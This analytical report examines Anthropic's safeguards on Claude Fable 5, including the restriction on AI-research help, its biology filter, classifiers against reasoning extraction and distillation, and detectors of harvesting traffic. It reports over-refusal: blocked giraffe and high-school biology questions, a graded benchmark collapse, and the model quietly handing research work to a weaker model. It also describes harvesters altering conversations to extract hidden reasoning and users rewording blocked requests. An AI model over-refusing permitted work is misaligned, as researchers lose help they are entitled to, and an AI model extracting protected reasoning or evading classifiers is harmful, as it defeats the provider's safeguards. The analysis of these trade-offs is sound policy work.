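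Neither side has shown whether it is more dangerous to depend heavily on one dominant laboratory's judgement or on the least careful of twenty laboratories. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a leading company can pull the rest of the industry towards better safety practices, and admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". His argument explains why Anthropic won't accept Howard's rule, but it will persuade only people who already trust Anthropic to lead.

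### Applied science

Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, objected on behalf of medical research. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes his parody of the model's replies: "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you." He imagined an Alzheimer's researcher getting a similar reply, and argued that concentrating these capabilities slows science and leaves humanity worse off.

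The examples overstate what the safeguard covers. A hospital group that trains a small network to find tumours in scans doesn't need a new chip or a pretraining pipeline for a frontier language model. But a group that trains a large model on DNA needs some of the same engineering, and its code may look very similar to a language model's because both models predict the next piece of a sequence. One commenter on Lambert's post about the reversal, who works on such genomic models, wouldn't even try to talk to Fable.

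That person may have been thinking of a different filter. Fable 5 also restricts biology, and did so very broadly at launch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a downgrade triggered by the question "What is protein?". Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August but still barred work such as virology and toxicology. Medical researchers probably lost more to the biology filter, so their troubles are weak evidence against the filter on AI development.

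Lambert makes a better argument, which doesn't depend on any particular disease, in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*. He describes science as a process in which many independent people evaluate each other's ideas: "You cannot have science advance only within a monolith." If the frontier laboratories keep the best research tools, outsiders will find it harder to test what those laboratories claim about AI. Anthropic answers that its restrictions leave the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work alone. That may well be true, but most machine-learning work isn't an attempt to check a frontier laboratory's results. Nobody has published an estimate of how much independent research the restrictions slowed or stopped.

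Lambert proposes a programme that gives academics and non-profit researchers the model without these safeguards. He accepts one objection, that a company may want to know who is using frontier AI. This objection supports checking who the users are instead of what they research, and by accepting it Lambert gives the provider more control than Willison or Howard would.

### Motives, and the 14-day wait

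Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, was concerned that the episode had hurt the reputation of AI safety. Goldman quotes him as writing that Anthropic's "secret sabotage" greatly raised the status of the argument that safety "has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". He was objecting partly to the secrecy, which Anthropic soon gave up. But the same suspicion applies to a visible restriction, because it still hampers competitors, and Anthropic had filed for its stock-market listing just over a week before it released the model.

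A provider can reply that it may choose its customers. Lambert grants that Anthropic was within its rights, and a restricted Fable is more useful to researchers than no Fable. But Ball was asking whether people should believe the reason given, and a right to refuse doesn't settle that. One way to judge is to see whether the company accepts limits that put it at a disadvantage. In June it hadn't accepted the limits Howard proposed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic thought the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, but indicated that it wouldn't pause alone.

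In November Anthropic took a small step alone. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and would like the law to impose a longer wait on every frontier company, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei considers this a substantial sacrifice because the American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

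The 14-day wait applies half of Howard's proposal on a very small scale. The leader abstains for two weeks, but nobody else gets the model in the meantime. Interconnects estimates that the public got Fable 5 more than two months after Anthropic finished training it. On the same schedule, with the new wait, Anthropic's researchers would still have a model for over six weeks before anyone outside could use it. Some of that time goes into safety testing, so the delay isn't purely self-serving, but it still gives Anthropic an advantage.

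The effect on the pace of progress is small too. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point where nobody can stop it. Even if all progress halted during each wait, that would buy

6 × 14 = 84 days,

which he finds so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. In practice a laboratory would carry on with its older models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports forecasts by the AI Futures Project that take this kind of detail into account. Keeping the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, and the six-week pause in pretraining would hold back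 dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are outputs of a speculative model with wide uncertainty, but Lifland still calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and sees value in practising the technique.

The wait is modest evidence of good motives on Anthropic's part, since a company that cared only about its market position would have little reason to hold back its own research. But waiting requires little sacrifice, and the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock-market debut, when looking responsible had some commercial value. Anthropic would answer Ball better by applying the same restriction to its own researchers for as long as it applies to outsiders.

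### Open-weight models as an alternative

If one provider turns a researcher away, the researcher can use another, or download an open-weight model and run it without a provider. The further open models lag behind proprietary ones, the more the researcher loses by using them.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between open and closed models by taking each open model's score on a common index and finding the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

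Other measures give somewhat different answers. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag for cybersecurity alone. The lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the shorter estimates may slightly understate the lag. Raschka adds that the closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

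Kimi K3.1 Pro outscores Claude Fable 5, the model whose restriction started the argument, on Raschka's index. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, about five months after Fable 5 came out. So the safeguard on Fable 5 withheld that level of general ability from anyone able to run Kimi for five months at most. The index doesn't measure skill at AI research, and Anthropic had better models by November. Still, the short gap limits both sides' claims, because Anthropic's restriction can delay a determined laboratory only briefly and an independent researcher's loss is also temporary, though it recurs with each new model.

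An open model is probably good enough already for the student debugging a training loop. Mozilla's analysis suggests that open and closed models both cope with tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, but differ on longer ones. The document-conversion team could use an open teacher, which would also avoid the terms-of-service question. But the benchmark group and the safety group want to study a particular commercial assistant, and they can't learn how it behaves by studying a substitute. Cost is another obstacle, because many university groups would have to rent extra chips to run the largest open models.

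Lambert has spent years building open models but still pays for the best closed ones. In Interconnects, he describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. After the Fable episode, he said that building open research infrastructure is a different job from securing access to the tools researchers use.

Moonshot, which makes the leading open model, is one of the companies that Anthropic and OpenAI accuse of harvesting their models' outputs. If providers stop this, open models may fall further behind and become a worse alternative for the researchers who depend on them, even though nobody has restricted those researchers' work. Lambert passes on a more hopeful guess from the writer Kevin Xu that laboratories relying on distillation never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead, so cutting them off might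 eventually make them stronger.

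## Whether a provider can tell harvesting from research in its traffic

A provider has to recognise harvesting in its traffic to close a harvester's account without also closing a university's. It can look at single requests, at everything one account does, or at connections between accounts.

Anthropic's February report approximates a prompt that harvesters used, which tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and asks for insights grounded in real data and "supported by complete and transparent reasoning". Plenty of honest customers write prompts like that. The pattern became clear only because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. The average account may have sent only a hundred or so. A provider that judged each request separately would have had no reason to block any of them, and one that judged each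 account separately might have mistaken the sender for a busy analyst.

### Single requests

Attempts to extract hidden reasoning are the easiest thing to detect in a single request. No customer is supposed to get Claude's raw reasoning trace, so a provider doesn't have to work out why a customer wants it.

Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier to tell harvesting from research. According to 许, its false-positive rate is below 0.1%, and the classifier comes close to the standard of Anthropic's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. It has blocked, for example, requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language and to write the reasoning between particular tags. By October it covered Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1.

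Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a two-stage design for a related task, stopping jailbreaks. The first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. It reuses computations the model has already made, so Anthropic can run it on all traffic. When the probe flags an exchange, a larger classifier checks both the user's messages and Claude's. Because a flag leads only to this second check, not to a refusal, Anthropic can let the probe make more mistakes. The whole system adds about 1% to computing costs.

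If the distillation classifier works the same way, it blocks an honest request only when both stages misclassify it. Reading the model's internal activity would probably help too, because the model has to start reproducing its reasoning to comply, however the user disguises the request.

Some requests are still ambiguous. A teacher preparing worked solutions for a maths class would ask for nearly the same thing as DeepSeek did in its prompts for imagined reasoning, so a classifier strict enough to block all such requests would also block the teacher.

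Anthropic has replaced part of this guesswork with a fixed rule. Its API returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's software sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. Some harvesters altered the earlier conversation to make Claude print the reasoning. Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now checks whether the earlier messages, tools and instructions are unchanged, and returns an error if they aren't. Developers can choose to have the API drop the reasoning instead. On several models the rule applies only to new API accounts, where Anthropic finds the highest concentration of distillation abuse, but on Fable 5.2 it applies to everyone. On some models, including Fable 5.2, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it, so a banned harvester can't easily continue saved transcripts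 from a new account.

The rule can be applied without judging anyone's purpose, which is an advantage, but it also means that some honest developers have had to change their software. Anthropic offers them other ways to shorten a conversation.

None of this helps against a harvester who wants ordinary answers. Benchmark groups and synthetic-data projects want them too, so the provider has to look beyond the request to tell these users from harvesters.

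### Accounts

Anthropic lists three hallmarks of a distillation attack: massive volume concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that matches what is most valuable for training a model. The joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI adds signs that a provider can find in its billing and usage records: accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that go straight to maximum use, and throughput on the scale of a large company. The agencies report that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, which would explain why some accounts use more than their subscription suggests.

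Much honest research also shows these signs. A university group with a paper deadline might open an account on Monday and send 50,000 benchmark questions by Tuesday, all in one template. The questions would probably concern coding, reasoning and tool use, which researchers often measure and laboratories often copy. The document-conversion team needed answers about some 260,000 pages, all for a single skill. A safety group measuring how much an assistant's answers vary will send the same prompt a hundred times, as will a harvester who plans to keep only the best answer.

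A harvester's individual accounts can send surprisingly few requests. By the counts in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), Moonshot's relayed requests averaged fewer than six a day per account, and Xiaomi's, spread over more than 1,500 accounts, averaged roughly 13. Even at the campaign's peak, Alibaba's accounts averaged only about 850 a day each.

A limit low enough to catch Moonshot's accounts would catch nearly every regular Claude user, while a limit just above Alibaba's average would still catch the benchmark group. Such limits most affect researchers who do all their work through one account under their own name.

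The other account signals are more useful for deciding which accounts to check first. A new account that reaches its limit within an hour is worth checking, especially if its owner claims to be a private individual. But coding agents now work overnight for one person, so heavy use of a cheap subscription is weaker evidence of sharing than it used to be.

### Connections between accounts

To harvest on a large scale without drawing attention to any one account, a laboratory has to coordinate many accounts and hide the links between them. The coordination leaves other evidence, such as the shared payments and synchronised traffic that connected DeepSeek's accounts.

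Anthropic uses metadata and irregular activity to identify accounts that belong to proxy services, then tries to attribute them to an organisation so that it can act against the whole group. Alibaba's campaign shows why this is better than closing accounts one by one. When Anthropic banned a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. A provider that looked at each account separately would mistake the second pool for new customers, when it was the same organisation continuing its work. Alibaba's software also added one fixed prompt to every request, which can connect accounts that have nothing else in common.

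When signs of abuse appear, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, Anthropic's systems can require users to verify their identity, and Anthropic bans the accounts of those who don't. This is a sensible way to act on uncertain evidence, because a student or a university group can usually pass an identity check, while a reseller with thousands of invented customers can't easily pass one for each.

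Some campaigns are obvious only when two companies combine their records. In Zhipu's campaign for cyber capabilities, another American laboratory's model solved security challenges and Claude mostly graded the solutions. The other laboratory would have seen a customer solving security challenges and Anthropic would have seen one grading answers, both of which researchers also do. This is a good reason for model providers, cloud platforms and API aggregators to correlate what they find, as the advisory recommends.

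Aggregators, which resell access to many companies' models through one account, make harvesting harder to tell from research. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, they automatically obscure information about the user. They are also convenient for honest researchers who want to compare several assistants, so a provider can't treat aggregator traffic as suspicious in itself. A careful harvester can also remove other links between its accounts, and if none remain, the provider can judge only by the text of the requests.

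### A detector that reads only the requests

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tests how much a provider can learn from that text. Its premise is that a harvester's requests may look normal individually but differ from normal traffic as a group. The detector takes a batch of 1,500 requests, from one account or many, and measures how far the batch differs from requests the provider already considers benign.

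A small language model first turns each request into a vector, a list of numbers, so that requests with similar meanings get similar vectors. The detector then compares two batches of vectors, X and Y, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD²(X, Y) = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)

k is a similarity score, close to 1 for two requests that mean nearly the same thing and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The first mean is over pairs of different requests within X, the second is over such pairs within Y, and the third is over pairs with one request from each batch. If both batches come from the same mixture of requests, all three means are about equal and the result is close to zero. If X is medical questions and Y is general chat, requests resemble their own batch more than the other, and the result rises.

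The score of an incoming batch T is its average discrepancy from 20 randomly chosen benign batches R₁ to R₂₀:

s(T) = (1/20) Σᵢ MMD²(Rᵢ, T)

Liu and colleagues set the alarm threshold by comparing 1,000 pairs of benign batches and taking the score that only 5% of the pairs exceeded. This required no examples of harvesting, which is useful because a provider rarely knows what the next campaign will look like.

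They tested the detector on 14 combinations of attack and normal requests.

| Attack requests | Requests treated as normal | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions generated to extract a model's medical knowledge | Medical questions from WildChat, a public log of chatbot conversations | 1 |
| Questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, placed in a template | SQuAD questions without the template | 1 |
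| Text selected from Wikipedia articles | Social media posts, news and film reviews | 4 |
| Random words or sentences based on Wikipedia | Items from four language benchmarks | 8 |

The detector raised a false alarm on 0.3% of benign batches. It caught every batch in which all or a quarter of the requests were attacks, 93.7% of batches in which a tenth were attacks, and 59.0% of batches in which a twentieth were. Six older methods, adapted to the same test, had false-alarm rates between 7% and 17%. One of them, PRADA, was designed for image classifiers, and in its original form it flagged 51.6% of benign users and 49.0% of attackers.

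The detector worked far better on larger batches. In a smaller test on five combinations, with one request in 20 belonging to an attack, it caught 1.2% of batches of 100 requests and 74.4% of batches of 1,500. As the data-analyst prompt illustrated, a provider can learn a good deal from many such requests together but almost nothing from a few.

These results are impressive, but they depend heavily on what counts as benign. In every combination, Liu and colleagues took the requests for setting the threshold and for measuring false alarms from the same source. The 0.3% is therefore the false-alarm rate for traffic similar to what the threshold was set on. A provider's customers send much more varied requests. A law firm that sends only contracts differs from average traffic about as much as a harvester does, and a detector this sensitive would very probably flag the firm's account.

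The benign batches also don't represent machine-learning researchers who evaluate a model, generate training data or grade another model's answers. SQuAD and three other benchmarks appear in them, but only as examples of what ordinary users might ask a model built for that task. The attack that places SQuAD questions in a template closely resembles how the benchmark group in case (b) prepares its prompts. The detector caught this attack every time, even when it made up only a twentieth of the traffic. Liu and colleagues count that as a perfect result, but a university sending the same requests would be wrongly flagged every time.

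The attacks are also old, with 13 of the 14 combinations using methods published in 2020 or 2023, well before anyone harvested long coding sessions or reasoning traces. And the provider needs a clean record of past traffic to compare new traffic against. When 5% of the reference requests came from attackers, false alarms rose to 62.7% of benign batches because clean traffic no longer matched the reference. A provider that discovers campaigns months late may well have attack traffic in its record.

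Liu and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds, human review before any enforcement, and a way for users to appeal. These precautions seem right for a method that measures only whether traffic is unusual.

### Accounts that move together

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) examines whether a provider can link the accounts in a campaign from their requests alone. The study assumes that the campaign has spread its requests over many accounts, each with an ordinary volume, and has left no shared payments or infrastructure to find.

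Khilar's method profiles the topics of each account's requests over one week and compares the profile with ordinary traffic from the previous four weeks. It then looks for groups of accounts whose profiles differ from ordinary traffic in the same direction. The best version ignores how unusual each account is by itself. For example, 50 accounts that all turn to school mathematics in the same week form a group, while a single account that asks only about chess does not, even though it is unusual.

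Khilar used about a million messages from WildChat and treated each internet address as an account. Khilar then replaced 50 real accounts with simulated harvesters, which together sent about 1,640 requests a week. After finishing the detector's design, Khilar ran it once on 17 later weeks. It caught simple campaigns built from existing datasets in 86 to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. Methods that examined one account at a time had caught essentially nothing on the earlier data.

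Khilar also ran Liu and colleagues' statistic on the earlier weeks, with thresholds meant to allow 1% false alarms, and got 11.6%. Real traffic changes from week to week, which a test on fixed datasets can't show.

The study explains that some harvesting campaigns escape detection because groups of honest users also act in similar ways. Hundreds of students may paste in the same homework, and a company may run one script from several accounts. A campaign is detectable only if it stands out more than the most coordinated group of honest users in the same week, a limit Khilar calls the benign-coordination barrier.

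In the extreme case, an honest group behaves exactly as the campaign does. Suppose such a group appears in a fraction π of weeks, independently of the rest of the traffic, and the provider accepts false alarms in at most a fraction α of weeks. Then

chance of detecting the campaign in a given week ≤ α ÷ π.

If the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks and such honest groups appear in one week out of five, no method based on requests alone can catch the campaign in more than 5% of weeks. Any rule that flagged the campaign more often would also flag the honest groups more often and exceed the limit on false alarms.

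Benchmark groups come close to this extreme. Khilar simulated honest groups that ran the test questions of GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, from three or ten accounts. These groups set off an earlier version of the detector in 79 to 80% of weeks, as often as distillation did. Khilar had expected the detector to recognise text generated for training, but it caught campaigns even more often when they used human-written questions. Khilar concludes that the detector finds coordinated changes of topic and doesn't recognise extraction as such. This is the most direct evidence so far on case (b), and a strong reason not to ban anyone based only on the text of their requests.

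Harvesters are also harder to detect on a large service, where they may be a tiny share of accounts. Khilar's 50 harvesters made up at least 14% of the accounts in each test, but they would be only 0.05% on a service with 100,000 accounts. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no method that was sensitive without raising too many false alarms. The test traffic also came from consumer chat. API customers send far more automated requests, so honest coordination is probably more common among them and harvesting harder to distinguish from it.

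The method works much better when some of a campaign's accounts are already known. When Khilar supplied 30% of the accounts, as if shared payments had already exposed them, the method recovered 96 to 100% of the whole campaign. That result relied on favourable assumptions, including a known number of harvesters, but it suggests that a provider can sensibly use payments, timing and infrastructure to identify part of a campaign, then use the requests to help find the rest.

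Harvesters spread their traffic and mix it with other people's, which weakens every method described here but often makes the harvested data less useful for training. In Khilar's experiments, campaigns that escaped every detector gave a small student model at most 42% of the improvement that an easily detected campaign gave it. Liu and colleagues also found that students learned less when an attacker chose requests that looked more normal. A company that relays its own customers' requests, as Moonshot and DeepSeek did, avoids this tradeoff. Those requests look natural, and they are useful for training because they cover what real people want. Khilar thinks it may be impossible to detect this kind of harvesting from requests alone.

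### The five cases

The table shows what each of the reference cases would probably look like to a provider.

| Case | Single requests | Account | Connections between accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Student debugging a training loop | Ordinary coding questions | Low volume, varied | None |
| (b) Benchmark group | Exam questions in a template | High volume, repetitive, perhaps at maximum use from the first day | None, or a few accounts in one research group |
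| (c) Document converter | One instruction repeated with different pages | Very high volume, a single skill | None, or accounts within one organisation |
| (d) Safety experiment | Repeated prompts, sometimes about the assistant's own reasoning | Moderate or high volume, narrow | None, or a few accounts in one research group |
| (e) Rival laboratory | Mostly ordinary, with some attempts to extract reasoning | Often modest volume | Many accounts with shared payments, timing or infrastructure, under false identities, which return after bans |

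If a provider looks only at their accounts, the benchmark group and the document-conversion team look more like harvesters than the rival does. The safety group may have the most trouble when judged one request at a time, because if it studies how the assistant's reasoning relates to its answers, it may ask for the text that a classifier protects.

The last column separates the cases much better, but coordination alone isn't enough to identify harvesting, as Khilar's benchmark groups show. It also matters whether the users disclose that their accounts are connected. Ten researchers can put their accounts under one organisation, and Anthropic already links accounts in the same organisation automatically so they can share saved reasoning. A harvester needs its accounts to look unrelated. When supposedly unrelated accounts share a payment card and take turns working through one list of prompts,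 an innocent explanation is hard to find.

False identities are similarly good evidence if the provider has established that they are false. A shared university network or a colleague's credit card can make an honest account look suspicious. Evasion is strong evidence too, particularly when the same work resumes from new accounts within hours of a ban. But someone banned by mistake may also open a second account, so one return is much weaker evidence than a thousand.

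Researchers who use a reseller because the provider doesn't serve their country are harder to tell apart from harvesters. A graduate student in Shanghai who reaches Claude this way may share accounts and infrastructure with a laboratory's harvesting operation. Anthropic can close the account because she is breaking its regional rules, but sharing that infrastructure isn't evidence that she is distilling anything.

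These signals detect deception, so they can't identify a company that harvests openly. Suppose a rival opens one account in its own name, pays the bill and collects a million ordinary answers to train a general model. Its account and requests would look much like the document-conversion team's. The provider would know whose account it was, and that might be enough to make it ask what the answers were for, but it couldn't tell from the traffic.

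### What the logs don't record

A provider's logs record what a customer asked and when. The provider usually has to infer the customer's purpose, and the logs don't cover what happens to the answers afterwards on someone else's computers.

Interconnects thought the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February were very likely the work of a small team that most of DeepSeek's training organisation knew nothing about. It expected them to have a negligible effect on the company's next model. The much larger traffic that Anthropic reported in September makes DeepSeek's interest in Claude look less casual, but it doesn't show what the company did with the first 150,000 answers. Anthropic could trace the accounts to particular researchers and still not know from the traffic whether their work ended up in a finished model.

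Grading requests are especially hard to interpret because they look the same in a research project and in a training pipeline. Anthropic found that Zhipu used Claude to judge model outputs and to score and filter training data, but those requests were evidence of distillation only alongside Zhipu's false accounts and its attempts to extract reasoning.

Customers do sometimes reveal their purpose. SenseTime had Claude write and run its distillation pipeline, so the conversation showed the project's aim. Coding agents will probably produce more such evidence, because they work with a customer's files as well as isolated questions. But the safety group in case (d) would also ask Claude to write a distillation pipeline for its experiment. Its code might differ from SenseTime's only in the size of the student model and the number of transcripts. A provider that treated any mention of distillation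 as proof of harvesting would therefore also flag the researchers who are most open about studying it.

Purposes also change. Even if the benchmark group intends to delete its answers, a new member may find the file a year later and train a model on it. The provider might learn of this only if someone releases that model and the provider tests it for traces of its own model.

The transcripts that SenseTime bought are even harder to deal with, because the people who wrote the requests may not have known they were supplying training data. Even if a provider examined every request and correctly concluded that each came from an ordinary person doing ordinary work, the conversations could still end up in a rival's training set.

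## What false positives cost researchers

A false positive is a legitimate request or account that a provider flags. A researcher can lose money, an answer from the model they chose, or the account itself. Most of the public evidence concerns Claude, and Anthropic's figures are easy to misread because they measure different things.

### What the reported rates measure

Goldman reported that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it expected the safeguard on frontier model development to affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. This share of all requests includes both correct and mistaken flags, so it doesn't show how many of the flags would be mistaken.

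The estimate also dates from the safeguard's first version, which users couldn't see. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly, with "very few false positives", whereas a visible one has to be more robust because people can probe it. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, a spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. The share of traffic affected may well have risen since then.

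According to another launch figure, quoted in Interconnects, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback to a weaker model. The figure is per session, and a session may contain hundreds of requests. It also includes fallbacks for biology and cybersecurity.

The distillation classifier's false-positive rate, the share of legitimate requests that it flags, is below 0.1%. 许 also reports that Anthropic charges for blocked requests only when the safeguard's false-positive rate is under 0.1%. Anthropic charges for requests that its frontier-development classifier blocks, so that classifier presumably meets the same standard.

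A classifier that rarely flags anything can easily meet the standard. If the frontier-development classifier flagged 0.03% of all traffic and was wrong every time, its false-positive rate across all legitimate traffic would be only about 0.03%. A low average rate is therefore weak evidence of how often a classifier wrongly flags the few people who work near its subject.

The rate also depends on what Anthropic counts as a mistake. According to Silicon Canals, Anthropic said its AI research restriction was meant to cover data pipelines for frontier-scale language models and low-level code for certain non-standard chips. By that description, blocking a student who filters web text for a tiny model is a mistake. But Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, describes the category as requests that "could help with the development of competing AI models". A good text filter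 could help with that no matter who asks for it, so a reviewer using this wording might mark the same block as correct.

### Three illustrations

The calculations below show how a false positive rate of 0.1%, the reported upper limit for the distillation classifier, can still cause researchers a lot of trouble. The other inputs are assumptions.

**Precision.** Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harvesting, and that the classifier catches 90% of it and flags 0.1% of everything else. Out of a million requests:

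| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harvesting requests | 900 | 100 |
| 999,000 legitimate requests | 999 | 998,001 |

precision = 900 ÷ (900 + 999) ≈ 47%

More than half of the flags would be mistakes, even though the classifier is wrong about only one legitimate request in a thousand. That share depends heavily on how common harvesting is. If 1 request in 100 were harvesting, about 90% of flags would be correct, but if only 1 in 10,000 were, about 8% would be.

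Anthropic would have to publish the share of harvesting that the classifier catches and the share of its traffic that is harvesting to replace these assumptions. It has published counts of harvested exchanges, such as the 16 million it reported in February, but calculating the share of traffic requires its total traffic over the same period. The 47% also applies only to single requests. Anthropic closes accounts on broader evidence, such as shared payments, so its bans could be much more accurate.

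**Concentration.** A classifier doesn't spread its mistakes evenly. If ML research is 1% of legitimate traffic and receives all the false positives, then

rate for researchers = 0.1% ÷ 1% = 10%.

In the extreme case, one research request in ten would fail while everyone else noticed nothing. Fable 5's biology filter came close to this. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous tester gave the model 120 multiple-choice questions from the academic benchmark MMLU, 15 from each of eight subjects. The filters blocked 43 of them. They blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, compared with 11 on virology and none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

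The overall rate of 36% means little, since it depends on which subjects the tester picked. The sample is also small and includes no machine-learning questions. But the test shows how an average can hide a filter's complete failure in one subject.

Vals AI, a company that tests models, found the same pattern on a larger scale. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that counting Fable 5's refusals as failures lowered its score on Vals AI's main index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank dropped from second to 94th.

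A false-positive rate measured only on ML requests is still missing. Ideally, it would include separate figures for debugging, evaluation and synthetic data.

**Repetition.** A coding agent may send hundreds of requests during one task. If it sends 200, each with a 0.1% chance of a mistaken flag, and the flags are independent, then

chance of at least one flag = 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

The flags won't be fully independent, because every request in a task concerns the same project and usually repeats much of the same conversation. This doesn't change the average of 0.2 flags per task. If flags came in groups of ten, only about 2% of tasks would have any, but an agent would struggle to finish those tasks. The useful number to publish would be the share of research sessions with at least one mistaken flag. Anthropic's 95% figure uses the right unit but covers all users and all kinds of fallback.

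Taken together, the last two illustrations imply that a researcher's agent, flagged on 10% of requests, would hit about 20 flags in every task of 200 requests. Researchers would surely have complained loudly about that once the flags became visible in June, but most of the public complaints concern biology. ML researchers therefore probably encounter far fewer flags than this.

### ML work that Anthropic's filters flagged

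Anthropic acknowledges in its developer guide that "benign machine learning work" can trigger the frontier-development category. Few detailed cases are public. In one from June, a user checking possibly incorrect mathematics in a published ML preprint asked Fable 5 to try to fix it, and Fable 5 handed the work to Opus 4.8. The user thought the quality was still high and wouldn't have spotted the change without the notice.

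This looks like a clear mistake, since correcting someone's published equations is very different from building a frontier model's data pipeline. It did little harm. But a user who is happy with the weaker model's answer can't easily know what the stronger one would have found.

Filters meant for other subjects can also flag researchers' requests. One developer asked Fable 5 about debugging, was flagged for cybersecurity, then got help with the same question in a new chat. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* (2026) lists bug reports from Fable 5's first days, including one from someone who only wanted to edit the résumé of an application security architect. An ML student whose training code handles passwords or network connections could be flagged in the same way, and that flag would not appear in any count of flagged ML research.

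The shortage of reported cases is weak evidence that false positives are rare, because few people will write a report about one blocked request if a reworded version works.

### When the model changes partway through

Fallback is much better than a refusal for someone who just wants an answer, but worse for someone running an experiment, because two models have then contributed to the result.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes the trouble Fable 5's safeguards caused evaluators. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, saw Fable 5 fall back to another model on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions, and published scores that blended the models' results. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the safeguards affected about 35% of tasks, sometimes switching to Opus 4.8 halfway through. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% on tasks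 that the safeguards diverted. Those were different tasks, so the switch may not explain the whole gap. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recorded each switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so the evaluators had to search the logs to see which model did what.

The weaker model also starts at a disadvantage. According to Anthropic's documentation, none of the permitted fallback models can read the reasoning of the model that refused, so the weaker model has to infer from the conversation alone why the earlier model took the steps it did.

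For about an hour after a fallback, the API may send requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker model so that the user doesn't pay for a refusal on every turn. But these answers don't carry the marker that normally shows a switch, so a researcher has to check the usage record of each response. A benchmark group that records only the model it requested would attribute Opus's answers to Fable.

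In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) told developers that when a program runs several agents, only the agent that meets a refusal moves to the weaker model, while the others stay on Fable. They also warned that every part of a program that sends requests needs its own fallback setting. If a programmer forgets one, a flagged request from that part gets no answer, and an overnight run may stop.

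### Reasoning requests and charges

Anthropic offers no substitute model for requests that are blocked because they ask Claude to reproduce its internal reasoning in the answer. It recommends rewriting the prompt instead. Its examples of prompts that cause these blocks include those with a scratchpad section that Claude must fill in before answering, and those with a field named "reasoning" in a structured record.

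Both are common in research. Many benchmark templates ask a model to write out its reasoning before its final choice, and many grading prompts ask for a record with the grader's reasoning and a score. A group that reuses such a template could have thousands of requests blocked. Anthropic might not count these blocks as false positives, because the requests ask for reasoning, even though nobody is harvesting it.

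Claude will still give a short explanation or the evidence for its answer, and users can read summaries of its reasoning separately. But changing the prompt to ask for an explanation or evidence can change the scores, so the group may have to retest its older models with the new wording before it can compare them.

The group may also have to pay for blocked requests. In June, Bricken and colleagues wrote that Anthropic didn't charge for requests that its classifiers blocked before any output. According to its *Claude Platform release notes*, Anthropic resumed charging on 24 September for blocks in the biology, frontier model development and reasoning extraction categories. It still doesn't charge for cybersecurity blocks unless the answer has already begun. If a request falls back after a charged refusal, the user pays for both attempts.

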